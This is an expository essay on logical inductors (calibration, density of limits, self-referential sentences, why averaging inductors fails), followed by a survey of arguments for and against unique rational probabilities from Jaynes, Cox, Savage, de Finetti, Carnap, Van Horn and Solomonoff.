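A weighting is roughly a way of picking out days, such as the even-numbered ones, or those on which the market prices the sentence above 50 cents. If true sentences are more common on the days it picks than overall, the sequence isn't pseudorandom for that market. One sequence can therefore be pseudorandom for Anna's market and not for Boris's. The criterion doesn't limit the market's running time, so Boris's program could spend a very long time each day calculating the digit. His prices would then be close to 0 or $1, and the weighting that picks days with a price above 50 cents would pick only true sentences. The theorem would require Anna to price the sentences at 10 cents but wouldn't apply to Boris's market, and both can be logical inductors.

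Anna and Boris are also both well calibrated. Suppose an efficiently computable sequence assigns a decidable sentence to each day. If a logical inductor prices the day's sentence at about 80 cents on infinitely many days, and the share of true sentences on those days converges, it converges to about 80%. Anna prices every sentence at 10 cents, and a tenth of them are true. Boris prices each one at nearly $0 or nearly $1 and is right every time. Similarly, a weather forecaster who always gives a 30% chance of rain, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is calibrated, and so is one who always knows whether it will rain.

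The theorem guarantees less when the share of true sentences does not converge. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on, where all the sentences in a block are true if one remote digit of pi is even and false if it is odd. If the first three blocks are false and the fourth is true, 1,000 of the first 1,111 sentences are true, or 90%. If the fifth block is then false, the share drops to 1,000 of 11,111, or 9%. For such a sequence, the theorem guarantees only that the gap between the average price and the share of true sentences returns close to zero infinitely often. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that individual prices there may be "pure guesswork", and two markets can assign different prices to the same sentence.

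### Why independent sentences stay uncertain

Limiting prices on independent sentences lie strictly between 0 and $1. Suppose Anna's price for an independent sentence A sank towards zero. A trader could buy one share when the price reached 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than $1 in total, but its number of shares would grow without limit. Since the theory never refutes A, there is always a plausible world in which A is true and each share is worth $1. With 1,000 shares, the trader would be at least $999 ahead in that world. The limiting price therefore can't be zero, and the same argument applied to the negation of A shows that it can't be $1.

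The trader never collects this money, but exploitation requires only gains in plausible worlds.

Garrabrant and colleagues also show that the limit stays a minimum distance from 0 and $1 that depends on how complex the sentence is. This distance also depends on the market, so the result doesn't determine the limits, even for simple sentences. For any given independent sentence, there is a logical inductor whose limit is as close to 0 or $1 as one likes.

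### A million days of nonsense

If two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both meet the criterion or neither does. Garrabrant and colleagues call this closure under finite perturbations. For example, Anna could replace a logical inductor's first million price lists with arbitrary ones. Her new lists might give 99% to "1+1=3" and 2% to "1+1=2", but the result would still be a logical inductor.

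The proof is simple when the nonsense lists are finite and every unlisted sentence has a price of zero. Suppose some efficient trader exploits the altered market. A modified trader can do nothing for the first million days and then place the same orders as the first trader, using a stored table of the nonsense prices wherever its formulas refer to a price from those days. The table is long, but its length is fixed, so the modified trader is still efficient. From day 1,000,001 on, it places the same orders against the original market that the first trader places against the altered one. It misses only the gains and losses of the first million days, which are finite, so it exploits the original market. That is impossible because the original market is a logical inductor.

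The same argument works for a billion days, or for a stretch of nonsense that begins on day 5,000. Given any two logical inductors and any finite number of days, a third logical inductor matches the first for that many days and the second from then on. A record of prices over finitely many days is therefore compatible with any limiting beliefs a logical inductor can have.

### Setting the limit at 0.9

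Finite perturbations change the early prices but not the limits. Sam Eisenstat showed how to change the limits, in a forum post that GreaterWrong (2016), a mirror of LessWrong, lists as *Logical inductor limits are dense under pointwise convergence* and dates 6 October 2016. "Dense" means that for any coherent probabilities, any finite list of sentences and any margin of error, some logical inductor's limiting beliefs match those probabilities on the listed sentences to within that margin.

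The proof is easiest to follow with a single independent sentence A. Boris wants his price for A to settle at 0.9. He runs LIA with one extra member in TradingFirm, the subroutine that combines all the traders. Eisenstat calls this member Vice. When the price of A is *p*, Vice orders 0.9 − *p* shares, so it buys 0.4 of a share at 50 cents, sells 0.05 of a share at 95 cents and does nothing at 90 cents. Unlike the firm's other members, which trade with small weights and limited budgets, Vice trades at full weight with no budget limit.

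Vice's order gains (0.9 − *p*)(1 − *p*) dollars if A is true and loses (0.9 − *p*)*p* dollars if A is false. Now average the two outcomes, with weight 0.9 on A's being true and 0.1 on its being false:

0.9(0.9 − *p*)(1 − *p*) − 0.1(0.9 − *p*)*p* = (0.9 − *p*)²

The result is never negative. At 50 cents, for example, Vice could gain or lose 20 cents, and the weighted average is a gain of 16 cents.

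MarketMaker, the subroutine that sets the prices, still keeps the firm's total gain below $1, and the firm's other members can still lose at most $2 between them. So Vice can never be more than $3 ahead in a plausible world, or the firm would be more than $1 ahead. Because A is independent, there are always plausible worlds where it is true and plausible worlds where it is false, and the $3 limit applies in both. It therefore applies to the weighted average too. If *p*ₙ is the price of A on day *n*, then

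(0.9 − *p*₁)² + (0.9 − *p*₂)² + (0.9 − *p*₃)² + … ≤ 3

The squares add up to less than 3 over infinitely many days, so they must shrink to zero, and the price of A converges to 0.9. Each day the price is 10 cents or more from the target adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so there can be at most 300 such days.

Boris still needs to know that the new market is a logical inductor. A member with no budget limit could lose money forever, and other traders could then make unlimited gains at its expense. The weighted average rules this out because it never falls below zero. Vice is never more than $3 ahead where A is true, so it can never be more than $27 behind where A is false (0.1 × 27 = 0.9 × 3). The proof that nobody exploits LIA then works as before, with possible losses of $29 instead of $2.

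A target of 0.999 would raise the limit on Vice's losses to $2,997. With a target of exactly 1, worlds where A is false would have no weight in the average, and nothing would limit Vice's losses there. This is expected, because no logical inductor is certain of an independent sentence in the limit. The construction also requires A to be independent. If the theory proved A, the plausible worlds where A is false would disappear, and Vice might keep selling a theorem at a loss.

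Two sentences A and B have four combinations of true and false. Boris can set any positive fraction as the target for each combination consistent with the theory, as long as the targets add up to 1, and Vice then trades in each combination. The same works for any finite number of sentences. Eisenstat remarked that, to his knowledge, this was the first logical inductor with a known limiting probability for a particular independent sentence.

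His own proof uses universal inductors, which Garrabrant defined in the forum post *Universal Inductors*. A universal inductor assigns probabilities to infinite strings of 0s and 1s and starts from a deductive process that publishes nothing. It becomes a logical inductor over a theory when one conditions its probabilities on the theory's published sentences.

Some of the disagreements that this theorem allows are hard to dismiss as differences of taste. Anna's price for the independent sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent" can settle at $0.90 and Boris's at $0.10. Yet for each *n*, the theory proves that no derivation of fewer than *n* characters leads to a contradiction, since there are only finitely many to check. Boris's day-*n* price for the *n*th of these theorems must approach $1 as *n* grows. He ends up 90% confident that a contradiction exists while becoming nearly certain, for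 each particular length, that there isn't one of that length. In the plausible worlds that support his view, the contradiction has a nonstandard length, meaning one greater than every ordinary whole number. Most mathematicians would say that Boris is wrong, but no trader can take unlimited money from him.

Adding the consistency of Peano arithmetic to the axioms would make Anna and Boris agree on this sentence. But the larger theory would have its own independent sentences, and Anna and Boris could disagree about those.

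### Close on every finite list, far apart overall

In Eisenstat's theorem, two sets of beliefs are close if they nearly agree on some finite list of sentences. A stricter measure, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between two distributions' probabilities for the same event, including events that involve infinitely many sentences. The limits of logical inductors are not dense under this measure.

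Eisenstat's argument starts from a world so irregular that no program can guess its truth values in such a way that each guess changes only finitely often and ends up right. Such worlds exist because there are uncountably many worlds but only countably many programs. The question is how close a logical inductor's limiting beliefs can come to beliefs that assign probability 1 to every sentence true in this world and 0 to every sentence false in it.

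Every logical inductor gives the irregular world a limiting probability of 0. Suppose one gave it 0.01 instead. A theorem of Henri Lebesgue implies that some finite set of facts about that world would rule out enough alternatives for the world to hold more than half of the remaining probability. Given those facts, the correct answer in that world to any further question would also have a probability above one half. A program could then calculate the inductor's prices each day and guess the answer that was more probable given those facts. Since the prices converge, its guess on each question would change only finitely often and end up right, which contradicts how the world was chosen. The same reasoning rules out any other positive probability. The imagined beliefs give this world a probability of 1, so the distance between them and any logical inductor's limiting beliefs is as large as it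 can be.

Sets of whole numbers behave similarly. Up to 1,001, the finite set 2, 4, 6, …, 1,000 agrees with the set of all even numbers, and a longer list would agree further, but every finite set differs from the even numbers in infinitely many places. Eisenstat was unsure whether to think of the space of possible beliefs as full of logical inductors' limits or as having large holes that contain none. The first picture seems more useful for comparing Anna with Boris, since any question they could ask each other involves finitely many sentences.

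It is less clear how far apart two particular inductors can be across *all* sentences. Garrabrant asked in *Universal Inductors* whether the limits of any two universal inductors dominate each other. Two limits dominate each other if there is some fixed positive fraction, say a thousandth, such that neither ever gives a finite string less than that fraction of the probability the other gives it. He left the question open. If the answer is yes, Anna and Boris may differ by a factor of nine on one sentence and by more on others, but for any given pair of inductors the factor is bounded.

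### Sentences that depend on their own price

For some sentences that refer to their own price, the criterion forces the price, and for others it leaves several possibilities.

The first case is the sentence that no price fits, "the price of this sentence on day *n* is below 50 cents", which has a separate version for each day. It resembles the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). If Anna's price were below 49 cents on infinitely many of these days, a trader could buy a share then, wait for the deductive process to establish what the price had been, and gain at least 51 cents. If her price were above 51 cents infinitely often, a trader could sell at a similar profit. The same argument works for any margin, however small, so the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* must converge to 50 cents. If the threshold in the sentence were 30 cents, the price would have to converge to 30 cents.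 Garrabrant and colleagues call this property paradox resistance.

Each of these sentences is still true or false, depending on whether its price was slightly below 50 cents, and its later prices move to $1 or $0 accordingly. Calibration implies that if the share of true sentences settles, it settles at one half.

The sentence "The price of this sentence on day *n* is above 50 cents" is true if the market prices it at $1 and false if the market prices it at $0, so a trader can't profit from either price. A market could also keep the price near 50 cents, slightly above on half the days and slightly below on the others, as long as no trader could detect the pattern.

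One can even write sentences for which any price is correct on average. Remote digits of pi provide an apparently random number between 0 and 1 for each day, and the *n*th sentence states that the number for day *n* is smaller than the sentence's own price on that day. About 30% of such sentences are true at a price of 30 cents, and about 80% are true at 80 cents.

| What the sentence for day *n* says | Prices on day *n* that no trader can beat |
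|---|---|
| its price is below 50 cents | 50 cents |
| its price is above 50 cents | 0, 50 cents or $1 |
| a random-looking number is below its price | any price |

The difference depends on how the frequency of truth changes with the price. A price is stable if the sentences are true with a frequency equal to that price. When the frequency falls as the price rises, as with the liar-like sentences, only one price can be stable. When the frequency rises with the price, several prices can be stable, or all of them. Predictions about people can work in the second way too. If depositors withdraw their money whenever they expect their bank to fail, then a confident forecast of either failure or survival can turn out to be right.

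In other cases, the arguments that the criterion fixes a price all work by finding a trader that profits from the wrong price. Where several prices are stable, no such trader exists, so the criterion doesn't determine which of them a reasoner assigns.

### Why splitting the difference fails

Anna and Boris could compromise by averaging their prices, but the average may not meet the criterion even if both of them do. Eisenstat asked whether such an average is always a logical inductor, as it would be if the set of logical inductors were convex. Garrabrant gave a counterexample in *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, a forum post of 27 September 2016.

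Suppose Anna runs any logical inductor over Peano arithmetic, and consider the liar-like sentences about *her* prices. Her price for the *n*th sentence on day *n* approaches 50 cents as *n* grows. Calculating that price takes f(*n*) steps, which may be a huge number. Boris builds his market as LIA does, but admits every trader whose running time is at most a polynomial in f(*n*). These include all the usual traders, so his market is also a logical inductor. But some of his traders have time to calculate Anna's price and see whether the sentence is true, and they push Boris's price towards $1 for the true sentences and towards $0 for the false ones.

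Anna's and Boris's prices for each sentence differ by nearly 50 cents on the day it comes up. They eventually agree on that sentence, but gaps that large never stop appearing with new sentences.

The average of their prices is close to 75 cents when the sentence is true and close to 25 cents when it is false, so an efficient trader can tell from the average price which it is. The trader buys a share at about 75 cents or sells one at about 25, waits for the deductive process to settle the sentence, gains about 25 cents and starts again. It never has more than one share at stake, so it exploits the averaged market. The average is also badly calibrated, since all the sentences it prices at about 75 cents are true.

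Averaging can fail for limiting beliefs too. A comment under *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* gives a counting argument that came out of a conversation with Garrabrant and Michael Dennis. If Anna's limit for some sentence is 0.3 and Boris's is 0.8, weighted averages of their beliefs can give any of the uncountably many numbers in between. But there are only countably many programs, and therefore only countably many logical inductors, so most of these averages are not the limiting beliefs of any logical inductor. The argument doesn't settle whether averages with simple weights, such as one half each, are always the limiting beliefs of some logical inductor.

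Another commenter wondered whether averaging would work for inductors that can see each other's prices. Garrabrant's counterexample would no longer apply, because its 50-cent gap lasts only if Boris's prices take too long for Anna's traders to compute. If her traders could read his prices, they would buy whenever his price was near $1 and sell whenever it was near $0, so her price could not stay at 50 cents.

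## The view that rational standards should fix one answer

Anna and Boris can work from the same axioms and the same list of theorems, and Anna can end up 90% confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent while Boris ends up 90% confident that it isn't. Many philosophers and statisticians would say that at least one of them must be unreasonable, and that a standard they both meet is incomplete. This view rests on the Uniqueness thesis, that for any body of evidence and any statement, exactly one attitude is rational. Permissivists deny this thesis and think two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree.

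### The same information, the same probabilities

The physicist E. T. Jaynes gave this demand its best-known form in probability theory. In *Plausible Reasoning*, the opening chapter of his textbook, he designs an imaginary robot and asks how a rational person would want it to reason. The robot should measure plausibility with real numbers and agree roughly with common sense. Every route it can take to a conclusion should give the same number, and it should never ignore relevant evidence. If its state of knowledge is the same in two problems, except perhaps for the names of the propositions, it must assign the same plausibilities in both.

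The case for uniqueness rests mostly on the last condition. Jaynes took a probability to represent a state of knowledge. If two robots with the same knowledge assign different probabilities, the difference must come from something else, such as a quirk of design, which is no reason to think a statement true. For example, Boris can make his inductor's price for an independent sentence converge to 10 cents by adding a trader with that target, although the target contains no information about arithmetic.

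The philosopher Roger White argued for uniqueness in "Epistemic Permissiveness" (2005). He rejected the view that the same total evidence could make it rational to believe a statement and equally rational to believe its negation. On that view, a juror could hear all the evidence and know that it permits either verdict. If she studied it carefully and concluded that the defendant was guilty, she would have to admit that the opposite conclusion would have been just as reasonable. She could instead have taken a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random. The resulting belief would, by assumption, have been rational, and she would have no reason to think it less likely to be true. But nobody thinks that taking such a pill is a good way to find out who committed a crime. White concluded that holding either belief in such a case would be arbitrary, and that the evidence therefore can't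 permit both.

*Belief and Evidence* (Schultheis 2018) raises a different problem for permissivists, about how a person's beliefs relate to her opinions about which beliefs are rational. Suppose some evidence permits any probability from about 0.3 to 0.7, but nobody knows exactly where the range ends. A person whose probability is 0.7 can't be sure that it is rational, but she can be sure that 0.5 is, so it is hard to see why she should keep 0.7. If she ought to move closer to the middle, 0.7 was not permitted after all, and the same reasoning applies to the new edge of the range. Permissivists have answers to arguments of this kind, and *On "Epistemic Permissiveness"* (Brueckner and Bundy 2012) argues that White's own arguments fail.

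Applying this to mathematics takes some care, because Jaynes's robot has no logical uncertainty. His "most primitive axiom" of plausible reasoning is that two propositions with the same truth value are equally plausible, and he applies it even where only "immense mathematical labor" shows that they are equivalent. For reasoners with limited computing power, the fairest version of his demand would count finished calculations as part of what a reasoner knows. Anna and Boris run different programs and have done different calculations, so their information may differ on any given day. This excuses some of their disagreements about digits of pi, but does much less to excuse disagreements about independent sentences, which no calculation will ever settle.

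Jaynes also made the mathematical claim that his conditions "uniquely determine the rules by which our robot must reason". This claim depends on a theorem of the physicist Richard Cox.

### Cox's theorem and the rules of calculation

In 1946, Cox started with an arbitrary numerical measure of belief. He assumed that a person's belief in "not A" depends only on her belief in A, and that her belief in "A and B" depends only on her belief in A and her belief in B supposing that A is true. A function *F* combines these last two beliefs to give her belief in "A and B". In ordinary probability, *F* is multiplication. For instance, the chance that the top two cards of a pack are both aces is 4/52 times 3/51.

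To find her belief in "A and B and C", a person can combine the first two steps and then bring in the third, or combine the last two and then bring in the first. Both routes should give the same answer, so

*F*(*x*, *F*(*y*, *z*)) = *F*(*F*(*x*, *y*), *z*).

Cox proved that a sufficiently smooth function with this property becomes multiplication when its inputs and output are suitably rescaled. He used a similar argument about negation to conclude that the measure of belief can be rescaled into a probability.

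Cox's theorem fixes the rules of calculation only up to a rescaling, such as squaring. Suppose a person always reports the square of the ordinary probability. For a fair coin, she reports 0.25 for heads and 0.25 for tails, which don't sum to 1. For two heads in a row she reports 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.0625, which is the square of 1/4. Her system is consistent, and anyone who takes square roots of her numbers recovers ordinary probabilities. The theorem also leaves most of the numbers open, as coherence does for a coin toss.

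Even the claim about rules needs more assumptions than many of its users realised. In *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern constructed beliefs about just 12 possible worlds. In ordinary probability, the product 3/5 × 5/11 × 11/19 is 3/19 whichever multiplication comes first. Halpern chose weights for his worlds so that all these fractions occur as beliefs about one set of worlds given another. He then shifted a tiny weight δ from one world to another in some of the comparisons. Combining 3/5 with 5/11 first still gives 3/19, but combining 5/11 with 11/19 first gives (3 − δ)/19. With only 12 worlds, no single chain of propositions has exactly these three numbers as its steps, so the two results need not agree. Both of Cox's assumptions hold, with a very smooth *F*, but no rescaling turns the beliefs into probabilities.

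In *On the Correctness and Reasonableness of Cox's Theorem for Finite Domains*, Snow (1998) replied to an earlier version of the paper, pointing out that Cox had explicitly required the equation for *F* to hold for all numbers, including those that never occur as anyone's beliefs. The counterexample violates this assumption. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern accepted the correction but thought it made the problem worse. When the equation is imposed on all numbers, it forces a smooth *F* to be multiplication after the numbers are rescaled, even without the assumptions about belief. Cox also needs a second equation, for negation, which Halpern finds hard to regard as natural.

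The mathematician Jeff Paris had given a rigorous proof of Cox's theorem in 1994 by requiring that chains of beliefs come arbitrarily close to every possible triple of values. No finite set of worlds can satisfy this requirement, but Halpern describes how it can be met by adding irrelevant propositions, such as the results of endless tosses of a fair coin. The reasoner then needs opinions about those tosses, which seems a minor drawback for most purposes. According to *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015), Jaynes's own proof is also incorrect as written, and no proof then available covered both a roll of two dice and the infinite spaces of functions that some modern statistical methods use.

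### Preferences, bets and free priors

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage derived probabilities from choices. He imposed axioms on how a person ranks actions with uncertain results. For example, if she prefers one action to a second and the second to a third, she must prefer the first to the third. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies all his axioms ranks actions by expected utility, using exactly one probability distribution. Her utilities, which measure how much she values each result, are fixed except for the choice of unit and zero point, the same two choices that distinguish Celsius from Fahrenheit.

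Suppose Anna is indifferent between winning $100 if it rains tomorrow and winning $100 if a fair lottery draws one of 30 winning tickets out of 100. Her probability of rain is then 0.3. If Boris is indifferent only when the lottery has 80 winning tickets, his is 0.8. Savage's axioms permit both sets of preferences. His theorem shows that each person's preferences determine a unique probability, but not that people with the same weather report should have the same preferences.

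Even this limited result depends on an assumption Savage makes about value. Someone who thinks rain has a probability of 1/2, but values a dollar twice as much on rainy days, makes the same bets as someone who thinks rain has a probability of 2/3 and values a dollar the same in any weather. Savage excludes the first description by assuming that a prize is worth the same whatever the weather. Without that assumption, the preferences would not determine the probability.

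De Finetti, who defended the laws of probability with Dutch books, was content to leave a person's starting probabilities open. Suppose someone considers an unlimited series of coin tosses and gives equal probability to any two finite sequences of the same length with the same number of heads. De Finetti proved that she then reasons as if the coin had a fixed but unknown bias, with a definite probability distribution over the possible biases. In this case, coherence leaves open only the choice of that distribution, which is her prior, the probabilities she holds before seeing the evidence.

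Her probabilities for the tosses determine the prior uniquely, but coherence permits any prior. One prior gives Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule that if the first *N* tosses all land heads, the next has a probability of (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2) of landing heads, which is 11/12 after ten heads. A person who puts her whole prior on a perfectly fair coin will give heads a probability of 1/2 after ten heads in a row, and still 1/2 after ten thousand. She is stubborn but coherent, so no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against her.

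### Maximum entropy and the choice of possibilities

Jaynes wanted to fix the numbers as well as the rules. His demand about equal knowledge does this directly in symmetrical cases. Someone who knows nothing that distinguishes the six faces of a die has the same knowledge after exchanging any two of their labels, so the faces must all have probability 1/6. Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy extends this to people who know a little more. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

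−(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ log *p*ₙ)

The principle requires a reasoner to choose the highest-entropy distribution that fits what she knows. A more concentrated distribution would represent information she doesn't have.

Jaynes's standard example is a die whose average over many rolls is 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5. Someone who knows only this has to assign probabilities to the next roll. Many assignments fit that average, such as a probability of one half to each of 4 and 5, or one half to each of 3 and 6.

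To find the one with maximum entropy, consider taking a tiny amount of probability from face 1 and an equal amount from face 3 and giving both to face 2. The average stays at 4.5. At the maximum, a change like this must leave the entropy level, since otherwise the change or its reverse would increase it. With natural logarithms, this gives

log *p*₁ + log *p*₃ = 2 log *p*₂,

so *p*₂/*p*₁ equals *p*₃/*p*₂. The same reasoning applies to every three neighbouring faces, so each face must be more probable than the one before by a constant factor. An average of 4.5 requires a factor of about 1.449.

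| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

The entropy of this distribution is about 1.61, compared with 0.69 for putting half the probability on 4 and half on 5, and 1.79 for a fair die. No other distribution with a mean of 4.5 has entropy this high. If two different ones tied for the highest, their average would also have a mean of 4.5 and would have higher entropy than either. This proof relies on the average of two permitted distributions always being permitted, so it can't simply be transferred to logical inductors, because the average of two logical inductors can fail the criterion.

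Everybody divides the outcomes of a die roll into the same six possibilities, but in other cases the division is a choice. In *What Logics of Induction are There?*, Norton imagines that someone draws one of ten tiles and reveals only that it was tile 1 or tile 2. Equal treatment gives each a probability of 1/2. But if "tile 1" covers tiles of four sizes, 1.1 to 1.4, equal treatment of the finer possibilities gives tile 1 a probability of 4/5. If it covers 104 sizes, the probability is 104/105. Splitting tile 2 instead would make tile 2 the more probable one. Norton considers the reply that one should first divide everything as finely as possible, and rejects it because no division is the finest, since one more detail, such as the number of bats in a belfry, can always be added.

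Physics has a real case, in which two particles can each be in one of two states and every possibility is treated as equally likely. If we count the ways to assign a state to each particle, there are four possibilities, and the particles share a state in two of them, so the probability of sharing is 1/2. If we count only how many particles are in each state, there are three possibilities, and the probability is 2/3. If two particles can never share a state, the probability is 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* notes that photons follow the second way of counting and electrons the third, while no known particles follow the first. Physicists had to learn this from experiments, because they could not have derived it from any rule for assigning probabilities under ignorance.

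With continuous quantities, the choice arises even when everyone agrees about what could happen. The encyclopedia describes a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot, where nothing else is known about the output. The probability that a cube's side is at most half a foot then depends on which quantity the reasoner spreads her probability evenly over. A uniform distribution over side length gives 1/2. A cube's side is at most half a foot exactly when its volume is at most 1/8 of a cubic foot, so a uniform distribution over volume gives 1/8. A uniform distribution over the area of a face gives 1/4.

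Jaynes hoped to solve such problems with his demand for consistency, which requires the probability to be the same in every equivalent formulation and may leave only one candidate. Suppose the factory's cubes have sides between 1 and 2 feet. A distribution that gives equal probability to equal *ratios* of length also gives equal probability to equal ratios of area and of volume. It gives a side of at most 1.5 feet a probability of about 0.585, whichever quantity one starts from. In the original problem, however, the sides can be arbitrarily close to zero. That range contains infinitely many halvings (from 1 foot to 1/2, from 1/2 to 1/4, and so on), and they can't all have the same positive probability, because the total would be infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Jaynes's method as progress where it yields a unique answer but notes that it sometimes doesn't.

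A similar obstacle arises with an infinite list of separate possibilities, which can't all be equally probable. Maximum entropy then needs an outside constraint, and there is no general theory of which one to use. This matters for arithmetic, where the independent sentences of a theory have infinitely many possible complete sets of answers.

### Requirements that fix every number

Rudolf Carnap, who developed the most detailed logical theory of probability, hoped that the meaning of a language would determine a single degree of support for each hypothesis, but he could not achieve this even for very simple languages. Suppose three balls, a, b and c, may each be red or not. There are eight complete descriptions of the balls, and infinitely many ways to distribute probability over them. Carnap preferred to divide it equally among the possible numbers of red balls (none, one, two or three),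 and then equally among the descriptions with each number. The description with three red balls gets 1/4, and each of the three descriptions with exactly two gets 1/12. After seeing that a and b are red, a reasoner therefore gives c a probability of 1/4 ÷ (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4 of being red. She has learned from experience, and her answer agrees with Laplace's rule.

If all eight descriptions are equally probable instead, the answer is 1/2, and it would remain 1/2 after a thousand red balls. Carnap rejected this option. He later replaced his preferred measure with a family of measures, one for each positive value of a number λ. For the red balls, λ = 2 gives 3/4 and λ = 8 gives 3/5.

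Kevin Van Horn succeeded, at least formally, where Carnap failed. In *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017), he imposes four requirements on the plausibility of a statement given a premise. Logically equivalent statements must be interchangeable. Defining a new symbol must not change the plausibility of statements that don't mention it. Adding irrelevant information to the premise must not change plausibilities either. Finally, if the premise shows that A implies B but not that B implies A, A must be less plausible than B. Van Horn proves that only one system of plausibilities meets all four requirements, up to rescaling. In that system, the probability of A given a premise is the number of truth assignments that make both true, divided by the number that make the premise true.

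Giving equal weight to every truth assignment that fits the premise fixes the probabilities as well as the rules they follow. It even gives the intuitive answer for a remote digit of pi, if the premise is only that exactly one of ten sentences ("the digit is 0", "the digit is 1" and so on) is true. Ten truth assignments fit that premise, and each sentence is true in one of them, so each sentence gets a probability of 1/10.

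Van Horn's system has serious drawbacks, though. Applied to the balls, it gives exactly the measure that Carnap rejected, as Van Horn himself remarks. A reasoner who expects red balls to be followed by red balls has to state that connection in the premise, and Van Horn leaves open whether premises can express every loose tendency of this kind. Norton's problem also arises again. If exactly one of A and B is true, each has a probability of 1/2. If we add a third statement C, which can be true only if A is, the truth assignments that fit are "A and C", "A without C" and "B without C". The probability of A rises to 2/3, although nothing seems to have counted in its favour. A method that gives a unique answer thus still needs a premise, and two people who describe a problem in different vocabularies can still disagree.

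### A prior over everything computable

Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior in the 1960s that seems to avoid choosing a vocabulary. It covers every sequence of 0s and 1s, and so any data a computer can store. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* defines it with a universal computer, which can run any program, including programs that imitate other computers. The prior probability of a string *x* is the probability that the computer's output starts with *x* when its program is generated by coin flips. Any particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 1/1,024, so any string it prints has at least that probability. Strings with short programs are therefore more probable than strings that only long programs can print. Up to a constant factor, the prior gives every string at least as much probability as any computable distribution does.

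Someone still has to choose the universal computer, which is roughly a choice of programming language. Suppose Anna's machine can run any of Boris's programs if a fixed 10-bit prefix comes first. Anna's prior then gives every string at least 1/1,024 as much probability as Boris's does. Some fixed prefix also lets Boris's machine run Anna's programs, so each prior is within a constant factor of the other. This follows from the definition of Solomonoff's priors, but Garrabrant left open whether it always holds between universal inductors.

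The constant limits how much the choice of machine can matter. Suppose Boris's prior gives the actual sequence a probability of at least 1/4, however long it runs. Anna's prior then gives it at least 1/4,096. Whenever she assigns less than 1/2 to the bit that comes next, her probability for the sequence so far falls by more than half, so this can happen at most 11 times. With a prefix of 100 bits instead of 10, it could happen up to 101 times. These errors may come at any point in the sequence.

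For short sequences, the prediction can depend entirely on the choice of universal machine. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) contrasts a natural machine, for which a string of zeros is simpler than zeros followed by ones, with a "gruesome" machine for which the reverse holds. After the same run of zeros, the natural machine's prior may predict a 0 and the other's a 1. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concedes that for any short sequence and any finite continuation, some universal machine predicts that continuation. It proposes putting prior knowledge in front of the data, in the extreme case all of science, so that the sequence is no longer short. This helps if the candidate machines are similar enough. But for any fixed body of knowledge, however long, some universal machine predicts nonsense after it. Excluding such machines requires defining a natural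 machine, and the *Treatise* admits that people have trouble agreeing on a definition.

Theorists usually respond by claiming only what holds for every universal machine. As *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains, all numerical statements about probability in this field then hold only up to a constant factor. If the factor is 1,024, the theory can't distinguish a probability of 0.3 from one of 0.0003. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) warns that agreement up to a constant is "a long way from" making the same predictions. There are also two further problems. No program can compute any of these priors exactly, and an unlucky choice of machine can do lasting harm to an agent that acts on the resulting predictions.

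### Where the extra agreement comes from

None of these results obtains a single set of probabilities from coherence alone.

| Standard | What it fixes | What someone still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Cox's assumptions | the rules of calculation, up to rescaling | most of the probabilities |
| Savage's axioms | one probability distribution; utility up to scale and origin | the person's preferences |
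| De Finetti's coherence | how probabilities must fit together | the prior |
| Maximum entropy | one distribution, where a maximum exists | the constraints and a division of the possibilities |
| Van Horn's requirements | every probability given a premise | the premise and its vocabulary |
| Solomonoff's prior | a prior, up to a constant factor | the universal machine |
| Logical induction criterion | limiting beliefs on decidable sentences | an algorithm, and with it the limits on independent sentences |

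Coherence is accepted as a standard of rationality even though it can be met in many ways. This weakens the objection that having many solutions disqualifies logical induction. By Eisenstat's density theorem, the criterion is about as permissive as coherence on any finite list of independent sentences.

Jaynes regarded coherence as only one part of a theory of rational belief, and he added principles such as maximum entropy to determine the probabilities. A supporter of uniqueness can likewise treat the logical induction criterion as a necessary condition that needs a similar principle added to it. This position is reasonable, but such principles have a mixed record. They work well for dice, where everyone agrees on the possibilities and the constraints, but for cubes and universal machines they move the arbitrary choice to an earlier stage, where it is easier to overlook.

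### Agreement after enough evidence

Statisticians who accept that priors can be chosen freely often rely instead on the idea that people who start with different opinions may come to agree as they see the same evidence. Vovk (2007), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, attributes the popularity of this idea among Bayesians to the "element of objectivity" it lends to subjective probabilities.

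Suppose Anna and Boris toss a coin of unknown bias. Anna's prior over the bias is Beta(1,1), which is uniform, while Boris's is Beta(10,1), which strongly favours heads. With a prior of Beta(*a*, *b*), the probability of heads on the next toss is

(*a* + number of heads) / (*a* + *b* + number of tosses).

| Evidence | Anna | Boris |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.909 |
| 7 heads in 10 tosses | 0.667 | 0.810 |
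| 700 heads in 1,000 tosses | 0.700 | 0.702 |

After 1,000 tosses, the starting opinions hardly matter. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962, which *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states for two people who watch the same sequence of events. Suppose every event that has probability 0 under Anna's prior also has probability 0 under Boris's. Then Boris is certain that their opinions will merge, meaning that the total variation distance between their probabilities for the future (the largest gap for any event) will shrink to zero.

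The theorem gives no bound on how long convergence takes. If Boris's prior were Beta(100,000, 1), he would still give heads a probability of 0.997 after seeing 700 heads in 1,000 tosses.

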